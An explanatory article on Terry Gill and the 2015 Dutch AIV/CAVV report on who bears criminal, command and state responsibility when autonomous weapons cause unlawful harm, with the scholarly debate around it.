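# Terry Gill on legal accountability for the use of autonomous weapon systems

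## Terry Gill and the question of who answers for an autonomous weapon

Terry Gill is emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam and a specialist in the law of armed conflict. He has advised the Dutch government on legal responsibility for autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without further human help once a person has deployed them.

The fullest text on the subject to carry Gill's name is *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by two Dutch advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV. It uses an example from the British organisation Article 36, in which a commander sends a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape into a populated area, where it attacks a school bus. No soldier chose the bus as a target. Lawyers disagree about whether the law can hold anyone responsible for the deaths, and if so, whether that is the commander, the operator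 who switched the weapon on, or the state they serve.

### When the law has been broken, and who can answer for it

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how force is used in armed conflict, permits some harm to civilians in an attack on a military target, so civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach. An inquiry into responsibility therefore begins with the attacker's duties.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. These include enemy soldiers, members of armed groups who have a continuous combat function, and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered may not be attacked, and an attack may not go ahead if there is serious doubt about a person or object. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete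 and direct military advantage. The standard is that of a reasonable commander who weighs the two in good faith on the information available at the time. Precaution requires attackers to verify the target, choose the weapon, timing and method that endanger civilians least, warn the population where possible, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the civilian harm excessive.

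In the case of the school bus, a lawyer would want to know what the commander had been told about traffic in the area, how the weapon had performed in tests, and whether another weapon would have worked. The AIV and CAVV expected that autonomous weapons would be unable to apply these rules by themselves for at least ten years, a period that ended in October 2025. They thought a machine could not tell a civilian who has joined the fighting from one who fires a gun into the air at a wedding, so people would have to make the assessment before launching the weapon.

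If someone did breach these duties, there are three routes to holding a person or a state responsible.

Individual criminal responsibility means that a person can be punished for a crime that he or she committed or took part in. The prosecution has to prove a state of mind as well as an act. The legal case is easy against a commander who sent the weapon out to kill the children on the bus, although the evidence may be lacking, and much harder against one who merely took a chance.

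Under command responsibility, a military commander is also liable for crimes by subordinates if he or she knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or have them punished. The commander's own fault is the failure to act, but liability still requires that a subordinate committed a crime.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state must answer for breaches of international law attributable to it, including those committed by its armed forces, but no one is punished. Another state harmed by the breach can raise it through diplomatic channels or before a court that has jurisdiction.

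An accountability gap exists when unlawful harm occurs and no person or body can be held legally responsible for it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* argues that this gap is central to the debate because inscrutable algorithms make intent or negligence very hard to prove.

### Gill's work and his part in the debate

According to the University of Amsterdam's *prof. dr. T.D. Gill, 1952*, Gill was born in the United States in 1952 and received his doctorate from Utrecht in 1989 with a thesis on litigation strategy in Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice. He taught public international law at Utrecht from 1985 to 2013. He held the chair in military law at Amsterdam from September 2001 to September 2020 and a second one at the Netherlands Defence Academy from 2005 to July 2019.

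Much of his work has been on manuals in which experts explain existing law to the people who have to apply it. The University of Amsterdam lists him as a member of the group behind the 2013 Tallinn Manual, on international law in cyber warfare, and its enlarged 2017 edition. He co-edited the Leuven Manual on peace operations and contributed to several manuals that the Dutch armed forces use. Between 2003 and 2008 he sat in an expert group, convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Asser Institute in The Hague, on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. The Red Cross published guidance on that question in 2009. The 2015 report uses the guidance's three criteria (enough harm, a causal link between act and harm, a connection to one of the warring parties) to explain what a weapon's software will almost certainly be unable to judge.

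None of the titles among the selected publications on Gill's university profile is about autonomous weapons. The publications cover subjects such as self-defence, cyber warfare, occupation and peacekeeping, and include a 2017 chapter on remote warfare, written with two colleagues, and a 2026 volume on military law that he co-edited. The main evidence of his position on autonomous weapons is therefore the 2015 report, which was written by a committee.

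Two Dutch ministers, Bert Koenders (foreign affairs) and Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert (defence), requested it in a letter of 7 April 2015. Two years earlier, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots, and a coalition of organisations had started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By the time of the letter, government experts were discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of arms. The ministers asked five questions. One was how the accountability mechanism might change for autonomous weapons. Another was whether the debate gave reason to revise the position, taken in a 2013 report on armed drones, that the same legal framework applies to every weapon system, however autonomous.

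The letter went to the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy, and to the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), of which Gill was a member. Each body supplied four members of the drafting committee. Gill, Larissa van den Herik, Hans Lammers and Wouter Werner came from the CAVV. Isabelle Duyvesteyn, Bibi van Ginkel, Mirjam van Reisen and Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant-general who chaired the committee, came from the AIV. The committee consulted an ethicist of technology, a researcher on sensor systems, a cognitive psychologist and a programme director of the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The AIV adopted the text on 2 October 2015 and the CAVV on 12 October.

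The report attributes all its opinions to "the AIV/CAVV", and no chapter bears a member's name. It is good evidence of what Gill was willing to endorse, but not of which sentences he drafted or which he accepted because seven other people wanted them.

His other formal link to the subject is DILEMA, a research project on designing international law and ethics into military AI. The Asser Institute runs it with funding from the Dutch research council. The project was under way by December 2020, when the institute announced a DILEMA lecture in *Remote, autonomous weapons and human agency* (2020). The researchers ask why human involvement in certain military functions is essential, where it matters most for legal compliance and accountability, and how engineers can ensure it. Berenice Boutin leads the project, and Gill and the computer scientist Tom van Engers supervise it. The partners include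 the Ministry of Defence, the arms maker Thales Nederland and PAX.

Gill and van Engers also supervised Jonathan Kwik's doctoral thesis, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024), which Kwik defended in Amsterdam on 14 February 2024. One question Kwik addresses is when criminal liability may be attributed for harm that such weapons cause, which is very close to the question here. But a supervisor need not agree with a thesis, so its answers are Kwik's, just as the views in the Asser Institute's *Killer Algorithms* (2021), an interview about DILEMA, are Boutin's.

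### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The 2015 report defines autonomous weapons narrowly. Such a weapon selects and attacks targets that match preset criteria, without human intervention, after a human has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. Only autonomy in selecting and attacking targets counts, so a drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it refuels itself in mid-air.

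The AIV and CAVV derived this definition from a common way of classifying weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the process of deciding what to attack.

With a human in the loop, a person chooses the particular target and the weapon strikes it. The Tomahawk cruise missile works like this, and operators can redirect its latest version in flight. Operators cannot correct some guided weapons in this group after launch, but these weapons are still semi-autonomous because a human chose the target.

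With a human on the loop, the weapon selects individual targets while a person supervises and can intervene. The report's example is the Goalkeeper, a gun system on Dutch frigates that shoots down incoming missiles. Its operators know what type of object it will fire at, but they do not select each one. According to the report, an engagement may be over before the operator can react, and the operator can then only shut the system down to prevent another mistake.

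With a human out of the loop, nobody can halt the attack after activation. Israel's Harpy is an unmanned aircraft that flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks enemy radar installations that meet its criteria. The people who launch it know the type of target, the area and the length of the flight, but not which radar it will hit or whether it will find one. Only weapons of this kind meet the report's definition, and few existed in 2015.

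The drafters wrote that their definition reflected those of several other bodies, including the US Department of Defense, but the American wording is wider. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes it as covering any system that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The attack need not be unstoppable, so the Goalkeeper fits the American definition but not the Dutch one. The difference also matters for newer equipment such as the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. If an operator can still stop it from firing, it is not an autonomous weapon under the 2015 report's definition.

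The definition also excludes software that proposes targets to a human who then formally decides. That is a considerable omission if *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) is right that armed forces mostly introduce AI by teaming it with people, and rarely as a machine acting alone.

### The narrow loop and the wider loop

The drafters distinguished two meanings of "loop" because they thought "out of the loop" misleadingly suggests that people have no part in the decision. The narrow loop is the weapon's own cycle of selecting and attacking a specific target. The wider loop is the whole military targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose a weapon and decide to use it.

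For the wider loop, they adopted a six-step description of NATO's procedure from a 2015 paper by Mark Roorda, one of Gill's two co-authors on the remote warfare chapter. The commander's objectives come first. Staff then identify and rank targets. The duty of distinction matters most at this second step, because they must separate military objectives from anything that may not be attacked. Next they compare the available weapons with the targets. In the fourth step, the commander decides and assigns forces, using detailed estimates of civilian harm. The fifth is mission planning and execution, which includes activating the weapon. The last is an assessment of the results and of whether everyone followed the law. The drafters warn that the real process often does not divide so clearly into steps.

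In the Harpy's case, humans are absent from the narrow loop but present almost everywhere else. They have decided that enemy radars are worth attacking, that this aircraft is suitable, and where and for how long it will search. The AIV and CAVV even say that the weapon makes no decisions, because it only applies rules that people wrote to what its sensors detect. They reserve the term "fully autonomous weapon" for a system with no humans even in the wider loop, which would follow rules it had made itself and choose its own objectives, time and place. In 2015 they thought it unlikely that anyone would develop one within the next few decades.

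Some critics dispute that a human role in the wider loop is enough. Article 36, the organisation behind the school bus example, wanted human control over each individual attack. In a paper of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, members of the green-left party GroenLinks criticised the government for promoting weapons with control only "in the wider loop". They wanted control "on the loop" as a minimum, and a ban on autonomous weapons. A Harpy would not meet that minimum, however carefully its launch was planned, because nobody can call off the attack once it is in the air.

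## The 2015 report: responsibility moves to the decision to deploy

In April 2015, the month of the ministers' letter, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published a report calling on states to ban fully autonomous weapons. *Mind the Gap* argued that existing law would let almost everyone involved with such a weapon escape liability for the people it unlawfully killed. The AIV and CAVV set out to answer this claim.

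### Why Human Rights Watch saw a gap

Human Rights Watch accepted that a weapon could perform a criminal act, such as attacking civilians, but argued that a machine cannot intend anything. International courts try only human beings, and a robot would neither suffer from a sentence nor learn from it. A prosecutor would have to look for a guilty person behind the weapon, and in most cases would not find one. The commander deployed the weapon but did not order the particular attack, and may have been unable to foresee it. A court could convict the commander for the deployment only if he or she intended a crime. Guilt would also be hard to prove, because the operator and the programmers all give the weapon something like orders, and each could blame the others. The organisation did not think the rules on liability for subordinates would help either.

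Civil claims also looked unlikely to succeed. Even in the United States, where suing is comparatively easy, the armed forces and their contractors are immune from claims over wartime combat, and a victim would struggle to prove a defect in such complicated software. A no-fault scheme could pay compensation but would punish nobody. Human Rights Watch thought punishment necessary because it deters others and acknowledges the wrong to the victims, and because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches.

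The organisation was writing about a different weapon from the Dutch committee. Its "fully autonomous weapon" operates, by definition, without meaningful human control, and did not yet exist. The AIV and CAVV were writing about existing weapons like the Harpy, which people controlled through the wider loop. Both sides could therefore be right about the weapon they were describing. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, found that much of the wider disagreement about a gap comes from different assumptions about the technology.

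### From the attack back to the launch

The AIV and CAVV began with the human decision to deploy the weapon. Any harm traces back to that decision, even if nobody chose the object the weapon hit.

The decision to deploy has to comply with IHL. The drafters interpreted this strictly, to mean that a commander may deploy an autonomous weapon only when it is almost certain that no violation will follow. A commander who launches one without enough certainty about distinction, proportionality and precaution breaks the law by launching it. In the school bus case, the breach would be sending the weapon into streets full of civilian traffic.

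The drafters therefore argued that responsibility shifts to an earlier moment rather than disappearing. It passes to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon and potentially to the person who activates it. They also argued that a commander cannot claim afterwards that the result was unforeseeable because the weapon was very complex or because hours passed between activation and attack. They saw both facts as reasons for more restraint.

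The AIV and CAVV limited this argument to the next ten years, because they were confident that people would stay in the wider loop for that long. They thought a true gap could arise after that only with systems that have no humans even in the wider loop, and they did not expect such systems for decades.

The weak point is the step from showing that a launch was unlawful to showing that a person is criminally guilty. A breach of IHL is not automatically a crime, and tracing harm to a decision identifies who made it but does not prove a guilty mind. The drafters recognized this in their chapter on human control, where they wrote that people make decisions throughout the targeting process and that the question is whether they acted culpably.

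McDougall also doubts that every unlawful death results from an unlawful launch. Other scholars had made much the same argument as the Dutch report, and McDougall replied that the law cannot require a perfect weapon, since human soldiers also make mistakes and no software test is exhaustive. If so, a commander could launch a weapon lawfully and it could still kill civilians in a way that nobody foresaw, a possibility that the words "almost certain" allow for.

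### What meaningful human control adds

The argument depends on a commander who can judge the risk, and the report's chapter on meaningful human control describes what that requires. The AIV and CAVV adopted three components of this control from a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to keep the attack lawful. The weapon must have been tested realistically, and the people who use it must be properly trained. An operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, does not have meaningful control.

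The standard is still lower than some campaigners wanted. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that favours a ban, asked for full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. The drafters replied that people have used weapons without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult.

These requirements make it harder for a commander to claim ignorance. If he or she has seen the test results and knows how many civilians live in the area, launching anyway is a choice that a court can examine. The AIV and CAVV used a list from Article 36 of factors that increase the danger: a longer flight, a larger search area, a broader description of the target, and more people and objects that happen to match it. A commander can limit the first three and can choose not to launch where there are many such people and objects. The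 AIV and CAVV also noted that several people usually take part in these decisions, so more than one may be held accountable.

They agreed with Human Rights Watch that individuals can be held responsible only if humans have control over the weapon. They wrote that this control ends when people can no longer predict how the weapon will behave, for example because it rewrites its own rules from experience, and they thought nobody should use such a weapon. The dispute is therefore about whether control in the wider loop is enough. If it is not, shifting responsibility to the decision to deploy also fails, because it makes the commander responsible for a decision that he or she could not properly make.

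### Deliberate and reckless launches

The AIV and CAVV saw no need for new law against a commander or political leader who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. Ordinary criminal liability applies, as it does to a hacker who turns the weapon on civilians. How someone programmed the weapon may help prove intent.

The argument depends mainly on recklessness, because few commanders set out to kill civilians but many might take a chance. The drafters relied on dolus eventualis, a civil-law concept that they treat as recklessness. As they describe Dutch law, a commander is liable for a war crime if he or she knowingly accepts a substantial risk that deploying the weapon in that environment will result in the crime. Their two examples are using the weapon in a type of situation for which it was not developed and leaving it to badly trained operators.

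For the second example, they cited a claims commission that found Eritrea responsible for bombing an Ethiopian airport with "utterly inexperienced" pilots. This is weak support, because the commission was ruling on a state's responsibility and did not have to establish what any commander was thinking.

They also make a slip in stating the standard when they first say that a commander is liable if he or she knew "or should have known" that war crimes could result. "Should have known" describes negligence, so it would cover a careless commander who never thought about the risk and therefore did not knowingly accept it. As McDougall explains, international law does not generally punish negligence as a war crime, apart from the special rules for superiors. The rest of the argument requires the stricter Dutch formula.

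Even that formula is hard to apply at the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who accepts a risk knows only that the consequence may occur. McDougall reports that the judges in the case of Germain Katanga read "will occur" as requiring virtual certainty. The earlier tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda had been willing to accept less.

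The AIV and CAVV described scholars as divided and the ICC's decisions as ambiguous, but conceded that the prevailing view excludes dolus eventualis. If that view is right, they wrote, there would be an accountability gap, though the ICC could in principle still adopt the concept. They added that no such gap exists at the national level, because every national legal system has some version of dolus eventualis.

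### A hypothetical case

In an invented example, a weapon searches for military vehicles. In tests in open desert, 2% of its attacks hit a civilian vehicle by mistake. A commander sends it into a town, where he expects 15% to do so, and it destroys a minibus and kills the passengers.

The launch was unlawful by the standard of the AIV and CAVV, because an error in roughly one attack out of seven falls far short of near-certain compliance. Whether the commander is criminally liable depends on the mental state the crime requires.

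| Standard | What the prosecution must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | He wanted the weapon to kill civilians | Acquittal, since he wanted it to find military vehicles |
| Article 30, on the prevailing reading | He was virtually certain that civilians would die | Acquittal if he expected one attack, which he thought 85% likely to hit the right kind of target |
| Dolus eventualis, as in Dutch law | He saw a substantial risk and accepted it | Conviction, if the court considers 15% substantial |
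| Negligence | A reasonable commander would have seen the risk | The fault is easy to show, but most war crimes require more |

The second row changes if the commander launches the weapon many times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* attacks is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is about 80% for ten attacks and over 99% for thirty. A commander who plans thirty attacks can be virtually certain that some civilian vehicle will be hit, although he cannot say in which attack. A prosecutor might argue that this satisfies article 30. The defence would reply that the court must look at each attack separately. The law on this point is unsettled.

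Whether the commander can be convicted also depends on the charge. The war crime of attacking civilians requires that he intended civilians to be the object of the attack, and he was targeting military vehicles every time he launched. Killing protected persons is a separate crime with less demanding elements. McDougall sees a "good chance" of convicting someone of that crime if they send a weapon into an area dense with civilians, knowing that it cannot reliably tell who is taking part in the fighting. That is more optimistic than the virtual-certainty test seems to allow for a single attack at 15%. If McDougall is right, the gap at the ICC is narrower than the Dutch drafters conceded.

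The commander might instead have had only the 2% figure and believed it. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, warns in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances. A well-trained commander would know this, but a court that convicted him because he ought to have known it would be applying a negligence standard. To prove dolus eventualis, the prosecution would need evidence that he realised the town was different and went ahead anyway.

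### Does national law fill the gap?

The claim about every national legal system is too broad to support the argument. The AIV and CAVV cite no survey of national laws for it, and they say that each country has its own standards and interpretations. Even a country that accepts dolus eventualis for ordinary murder may define the war crime of attacking civilians in the Rome Statute's words, "intentionally directing attacks". Its courts could then face the same difficulty as the ICC. Someone also has to bring the case, and Bo lists a lack of political will among the reasons prosecutions over the conduct of hostilities are so rare.

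Treating dolus eventualis as another word for recklessness is a smaller problem. In common-law systems, recklessness generally means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Dolus eventualis, at least in the Dutch formula, also requires the person to accept the risk. A commander who saw the risk but sincerely trusted that nothing would go wrong may be reckless without having accepted it. He would have trouble persuading a court of that trust at an expected 15% but might succeed at 3%, so the difference matters most for weapons that are fairly good.

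Recklessness poses its own difficulty because the risk must be unreasonable. If a weapon has passed its legal review and its operator uses it as intended, McDougall doubts that a court could clearly find a departure from what a reasonable person would do.

The AIV and CAVV thought it easier to prove that a commander was aware of a possible result than that he or she intended it. That is plausible if there are records. They reported a complaint by Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur, that existing unmanned weapons stored no information that investigators could use, and suggested that autonomous weapons could carry a data recorder. A recorder would show what the weapon detected and did, but a court would need briefings, test reports and messages from before the launch to establish what the commander had been thinking.

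### Heller and Bo on mistakes in war

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, is less worried about these difficulties. Heller (2023) argued that an accountability gap is a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. For example, a soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for an enemy tank is not a war criminal. Heller sees no gap when someone launches an autonomous weapon with intent, knowledge or recklessness, although he concedes in a footnote that the Rome Statute generally excludes recklessness and that customary law accepts it only sometimes.

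Heller adds that inferring what a defendant knew from circumstantial evidence is a problem throughout criminal law. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly claim ignorance. This supports the Dutch argument more strongly for a second unlawful attack than for the first.

Heller even thinks that the large number of people involved could help in holding someone accountable. Suppose a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones. The officer who activated it may not have known of the flaw, but a programmer who did could be guilty of aiding and abetting. But McDougall had already pointed out that an accomplice needs a principal who committed the crime, and an innocent officer is not one. Also, programmers usually finish their work before the war begins, which makes it hard to connect their conduct to an armed conflict.

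In a 2025 exchange in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Bo agreed that the law already leaves many wartime mistakes unpunished, but not that this is inevitable. Calling something a mistake can hide failures throughout the targeting process, in which each person can believe that someone else was to blame. Bo also argued that no one can compare the two gaps neatly, because good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and human and machine errors cause one another. In a "forced error", for example, a person makes the final mistake, but earlier faults in the system made it unavoidable. Bo took the term from Jonathan Kwik's thesis, which Gill co-supervised.

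Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that the comparison is an empirical matter and that the state wanting to use the weapon must prove it performs at least as well as soldiers would. Soldiers also face situations their training did not cover, and no exercise can reproduce a real fear of death. The reply does not return to criminal liability. It is a reasonable answer to someone who wants a ban because machines make mistakes, but it does not help a court decide whether a particular commander took an unacceptable risk.

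Bo expects criminal law to move towards judging what people knew and which risks they took, which is the direction the AIV and CAVV had chosen. But Bo warns against holding the commander responsible whenever it is unclear who is accountable. In aviation, automated systems took over more of the flying while blame for accidents stayed with the pilot. Moving responsibility to the decision to deploy carries a similar danger. If a manufacturer hides a bad test result, investigators will look first at the commander who relied on the weapon, who may not be to blame.

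## The 2015 report: command responsibility and the responsibility of the state

The AIV and CAVV thought that command responsibility, the liability of superiors for their subordinates' crimes, would help close the accountability gap only in a narrow set of cases. Writers who want to close the gap often turn to it because a superior can be guilty under it without having intended any harm.

### When a superior is liable

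Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out command responsibility for the ICC, and the Dutch International Crimes Act puts it into national law. The prosecution must prove that the people who committed the crimes were under the military commander's command or authority. It must also prove that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crimes or were about to. Finally, it must prove that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

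The conditions for civilian superiors, such as ministers, are stricter. Spadaro (2023) explains in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that a civilian must have known of the crimes or have "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

Command responsibility is attractive because the words "should have known" in article 28 make negligence enough for liability, whereas most war crimes require more than negligence. This applies only to negligence about crimes that subordinates commit.

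### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

The AIV and CAVV wrote that an autonomous weapon cannot be a subordinate, so command responsibility does not make a commander liable for the attacks it carries out. States developed the doctrine for relationships between human beings, and nobody can blame a superior for failing to punish a machine. Their report cites Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* in support of this point.

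The argument from punishment is not enough by itself, because Article 28 also covers a failure to prevent crimes, and a commander can prevent an attack by not letting anyone switch the weapon on. Spadaro, an international lawyer at Utrecht, gives further reasons.

Command responsibility requires a superior to have effective control over subordinates, which means the material ability to prevent or repress their crimes or to report them. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges listed signs of such control, including the power to ensure that forces obey orders, to promote or discipline them, and to start investigations. In *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) treated the weapon as a subordinate, pointing out that a commander can withdraw or replace it, or confine it to an area and a period. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions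 about all their other weapons too, and nobody considers those subordinates.

The other obstacle is that a superior is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime, including its mental element, which a machine cannot have. According to Spadaro, Buchan and Tsagourias consider the outward act, such as an attack on civilians, sufficient. They point to cases in which a superior remains liable even though the subordinate has a personal excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptions for particular people, whereas no machine can form the required intent. Spadaro's reading of the existing law is more convincing, because the other reading would hold a commander responsible for a crime that nobody had committed.

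### Crimes by the people who use the weapon

The doctrine still applies where a commander knew or should have known that a human subordinate was using an autonomous weapon to commit international crimes. Suppose an operator deliberately widens the weapon's target description to include civilian buses. A colonel who reads the attack reports and does nothing is liable, just as if the operator had used a rifle.

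Command responsibility is much less useful where the operator knowingly took a risk with civilian lives. In the invented minibus case, suppose a captain launched the weapon, and a colonel should have known of the plan and stopped it. If the ICC acquits the captain because he was not virtually certain that civilians would die, it must acquit the colonel too, however negligent the colonel was. A Dutch court could convict the captain based on dolus eventualis, and the colonel's negligence would then matter. The gap at the ICC, which the drafters conceded, therefore extends to commanders.

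Spadaro accepts that a weapon's first malfunction may leave both operator and superior free of criminal liability, but it puts both on notice. If the operator uses the faulty weapon again with the state of mind that the crime requires, a superior who allowed it is liable. To avoid this, the superior may have to withdraw the weapon until engineers have corrected it. Superiors can also order reports on each attack, train operators to recognise faults and shut the weapon down, and limit where and for how long they use it. Neither these measures nor liability for later use helps the victims of the first attack.

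### When the operator knows more than the commander

The AIV and CAVV foresaw a problem if the operators understood the weapon far better than their commander. An operator might know that a particular setting makes the weapon ignore the markings on ambulances, while the commander sees only that the weapon flew its mission and hit four vehicles. In that case, it is hard to say that the commander should have known of a crime.

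A commander's ignorance of a weapon may itself be a failure. Spadaro derives a duty to understand the weapon from the obligation to take constant care to spare civilians. A commander must know enough to tell whether subordinates can use the weapon lawfully and are doing so. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues that the "should have known" standard may lose its coherence because it presumes an understanding that commanders may no longer have. Still, a court could hardly expect a commander to discover what the armed forces never taught and the manufacturer never disclosed.

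The report's remedy was the weapons review required by article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under that article, states that develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law permits it. The Dutch government had set up a committee for this purpose in June 2014. The committee advises the minister of defence on buying, possessing and using non-nuclear weapons. Its members come from the armed forces and the ministry, and it may consult outsiders such as research institutes, arms companies and campaign groups. The aim was a review procedure that would enable commanders to accept and carry out their responsibilities properly.

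This is a bigger task than the one in article 36, which covers whether the weapon is lawful, not whether the officer who will command its operators is competent. The drafters did not explain how a review would do this. A committee could approve a weapon on condition that every commander receives the test results and passes a course on the weapon's known faults. But the Dutch committee can only advise, and it is part of the ministry that wants the weapon.

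### Margulies's proposal to change the doctrine

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, wanted to adapt command responsibility to computer-guided force. His chapter appeared in the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare* (2017), which also contains Gill's co-written chapter on remote warfare. Spadaro counts it among the proposals to reshape the doctrine to cover some wrongful acts of machines. The commander would answer for the weapon as a superior answers for soldiers. Spadaro also cites Margulies as saying that commanders must understand the technology well enough to judge whether its use is lawful.

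Suppose the commander in the school bus example had received reports that the weapon confused buses with army trucks but never read them. Under the approach of the AIV and CAVV, the prosecution would have to prove that he knowingly accepted a substantial risk, which is difficult if he did not know of the problem. If the doctrine of command responsibility were adapted to cover the weapon itself, the prosecution could succeed by showing that he should have read the reports, without having to find a guilty operator. Commanders would then have a strong reason to keep checking how their weapons perform.

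This approach would allow a person to be convicted of a war crime for carelessness. Spadaro objects that whoever is nominally in control would be liable every time, which would violate the principle that there is no punishment without fault. The approach would also require an amendment to the Rome Statute, a new treaty or a change in state practice, and Spadaro doubts that such a change is necessary or useful. The Dutch position avoids these problems and needs no new law, but it leaves a careless commander unpunished unless a human subordinate committed a crime.

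A supporter of Margulies could reply that article 28 already punishes commanders who are careless about their soldiers, and that carelessness about a weapon can kill just as many people. But in the soldiers' case, someone committed a crime that the commander could have stopped. A state that finds this difference unimportant could create a separate offence of negligently supervising a weapon, with a lower penalty, without treating the weapon as a soldier.

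Gerald Mako's 2026 essay for the Lieber Institute conflates the two positions. Mako writes that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons, but later recommends using it, without a new treaty, against commanders who deploy a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects. Such a commander may be liable for the decision to deploy, and prosecutors do not need the doctrine of command responsibility to make that case.

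### When everyone obeyed the law and the weapon still went wrong

The last criminal law scenario in the 2015 report is a weapon programmed and deployed in accordance with IHL that later violates it, for instance because of hacking or a technical failure. The AIV and CAVV did not consider this fundamentally different from the failure of any other weapon. They acknowledged that the risk grows as weapons become more complex. It also grows as armed forces link more systems, because engineers can then no longer show by calculation that the combined system will work predictably.

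The drafters reasoned that a commander who deploys the weapon despite a significant risk of technical failure may be reckless, so they did not regard every malfunction as an accident. Their reasoning implies that no one is criminally liable for failures whose risk was small or that nobody could have known about.

Their description of the scenario raises a difficulty that they did not address. IHL binds people and states, not machines, so if everyone who handled the weapon complied with the law, it is unclear who broke it. A criminal court can leave this question open, since it will acquit for lack of a guilty mind, but the outcome of a claim against a state may depend on the answer.

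### Attribution and breach

The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

Attribution means the law treats someone's conduct as the state's own. The AIV and CAVV took their list of whose conduct is attributable from the Red Cross's study of customary law. A state is responsible for its organs, including its armed forces, and for people or bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for people who in fact act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private people whose conduct it adopts as its own. Soldiers' official acts are attributed to the state even when the soldiers exceed their orders.

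A state breaches an obligation when it fails to do what that obligation requires. Most obligations do not depend on intent, and a breach need not cause damage. A state can therefore be responsible when no individual is guilty. Suppose a procurement office bought the weapon without asking for test data, the army gave its commanders half a day's training, and the commander relied on both in good faith. Perhaps none of these people had the state of mind required for a war crime, but their combined conduct may put the state in breach.

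The drafters placed great weight on such failures before the attack. They wrote that states' duty of care includes buying from reliable producers, testing weapons adequately, and training and informing commanders. Commanders must understand a weapon well enough to anticipate the consequences of using it, and the state must make sure they do. A state that neglects this can be accountable under international law, and the drafters cited article 36 in particular. The duty usefully corrects for placing responsibility on the person who decides to deploy the weapon. If bad test results never reached the commander, a claim against the state can concern the people who should have obtained those results.

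*State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2022) developed this idea much further. Gill helps supervise Boutin's DILEMA project but did not write the article. Boutin argues that states must build their legal obligations into military AI while they design, train and test it. If engineers find that a system cannot comply, the state has to stop developing it or redesign it to include enough human involvement. A state that buys a system is not excused by failing to ask questions about it, even if the supplier claims secrecy. Boutin also argues that article 36 reviews should cover some software that is not itself a weapon, because article 36 applies to any new "means or method of warfare".

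### Whose conduct counts when a machine selects the target

Boutin sees a possible obstacle to attribution. A state can act only through human beings, so some human conduct must have contributed to the breach. If an operator formally supervises a system but has no real influence on what it does, the operator's conduct may not be enough.

Boutin bases attribution on the conduct of the people who did have influence. When a soldier uses image recognition as an aid but can also see the target, that is the soldier's own conduct. When an air defence system fires automatically, it is the decision to deploy the system and set limits on when it may fire. Software that recommends targets is harder to classify. According to an Israeli source quoted by the magazine *+972*, whom Bo cites, personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a target that the Lavender system had marked. If an operator's approval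 is little more than a formality, Boutin would rely on the conduct of those who adopted the system. Boutin therefore finds no responsibility gap for states, because someone always had influence.

The AIV and CAVV also based commanders' responsibility on an earlier decision, but this reasoning works better for states because no one has to prove a guilty mind.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022), also at the Asser Institute, reached the same result more simply by denying that attribution requires a causal link between the human act and the harm. A commander is an organ of the state, so the state is responsible if deploying the weapon was unlawful. This makes Boutin's search for the most influential person largely unnecessary for weapons that soldiers deploy.

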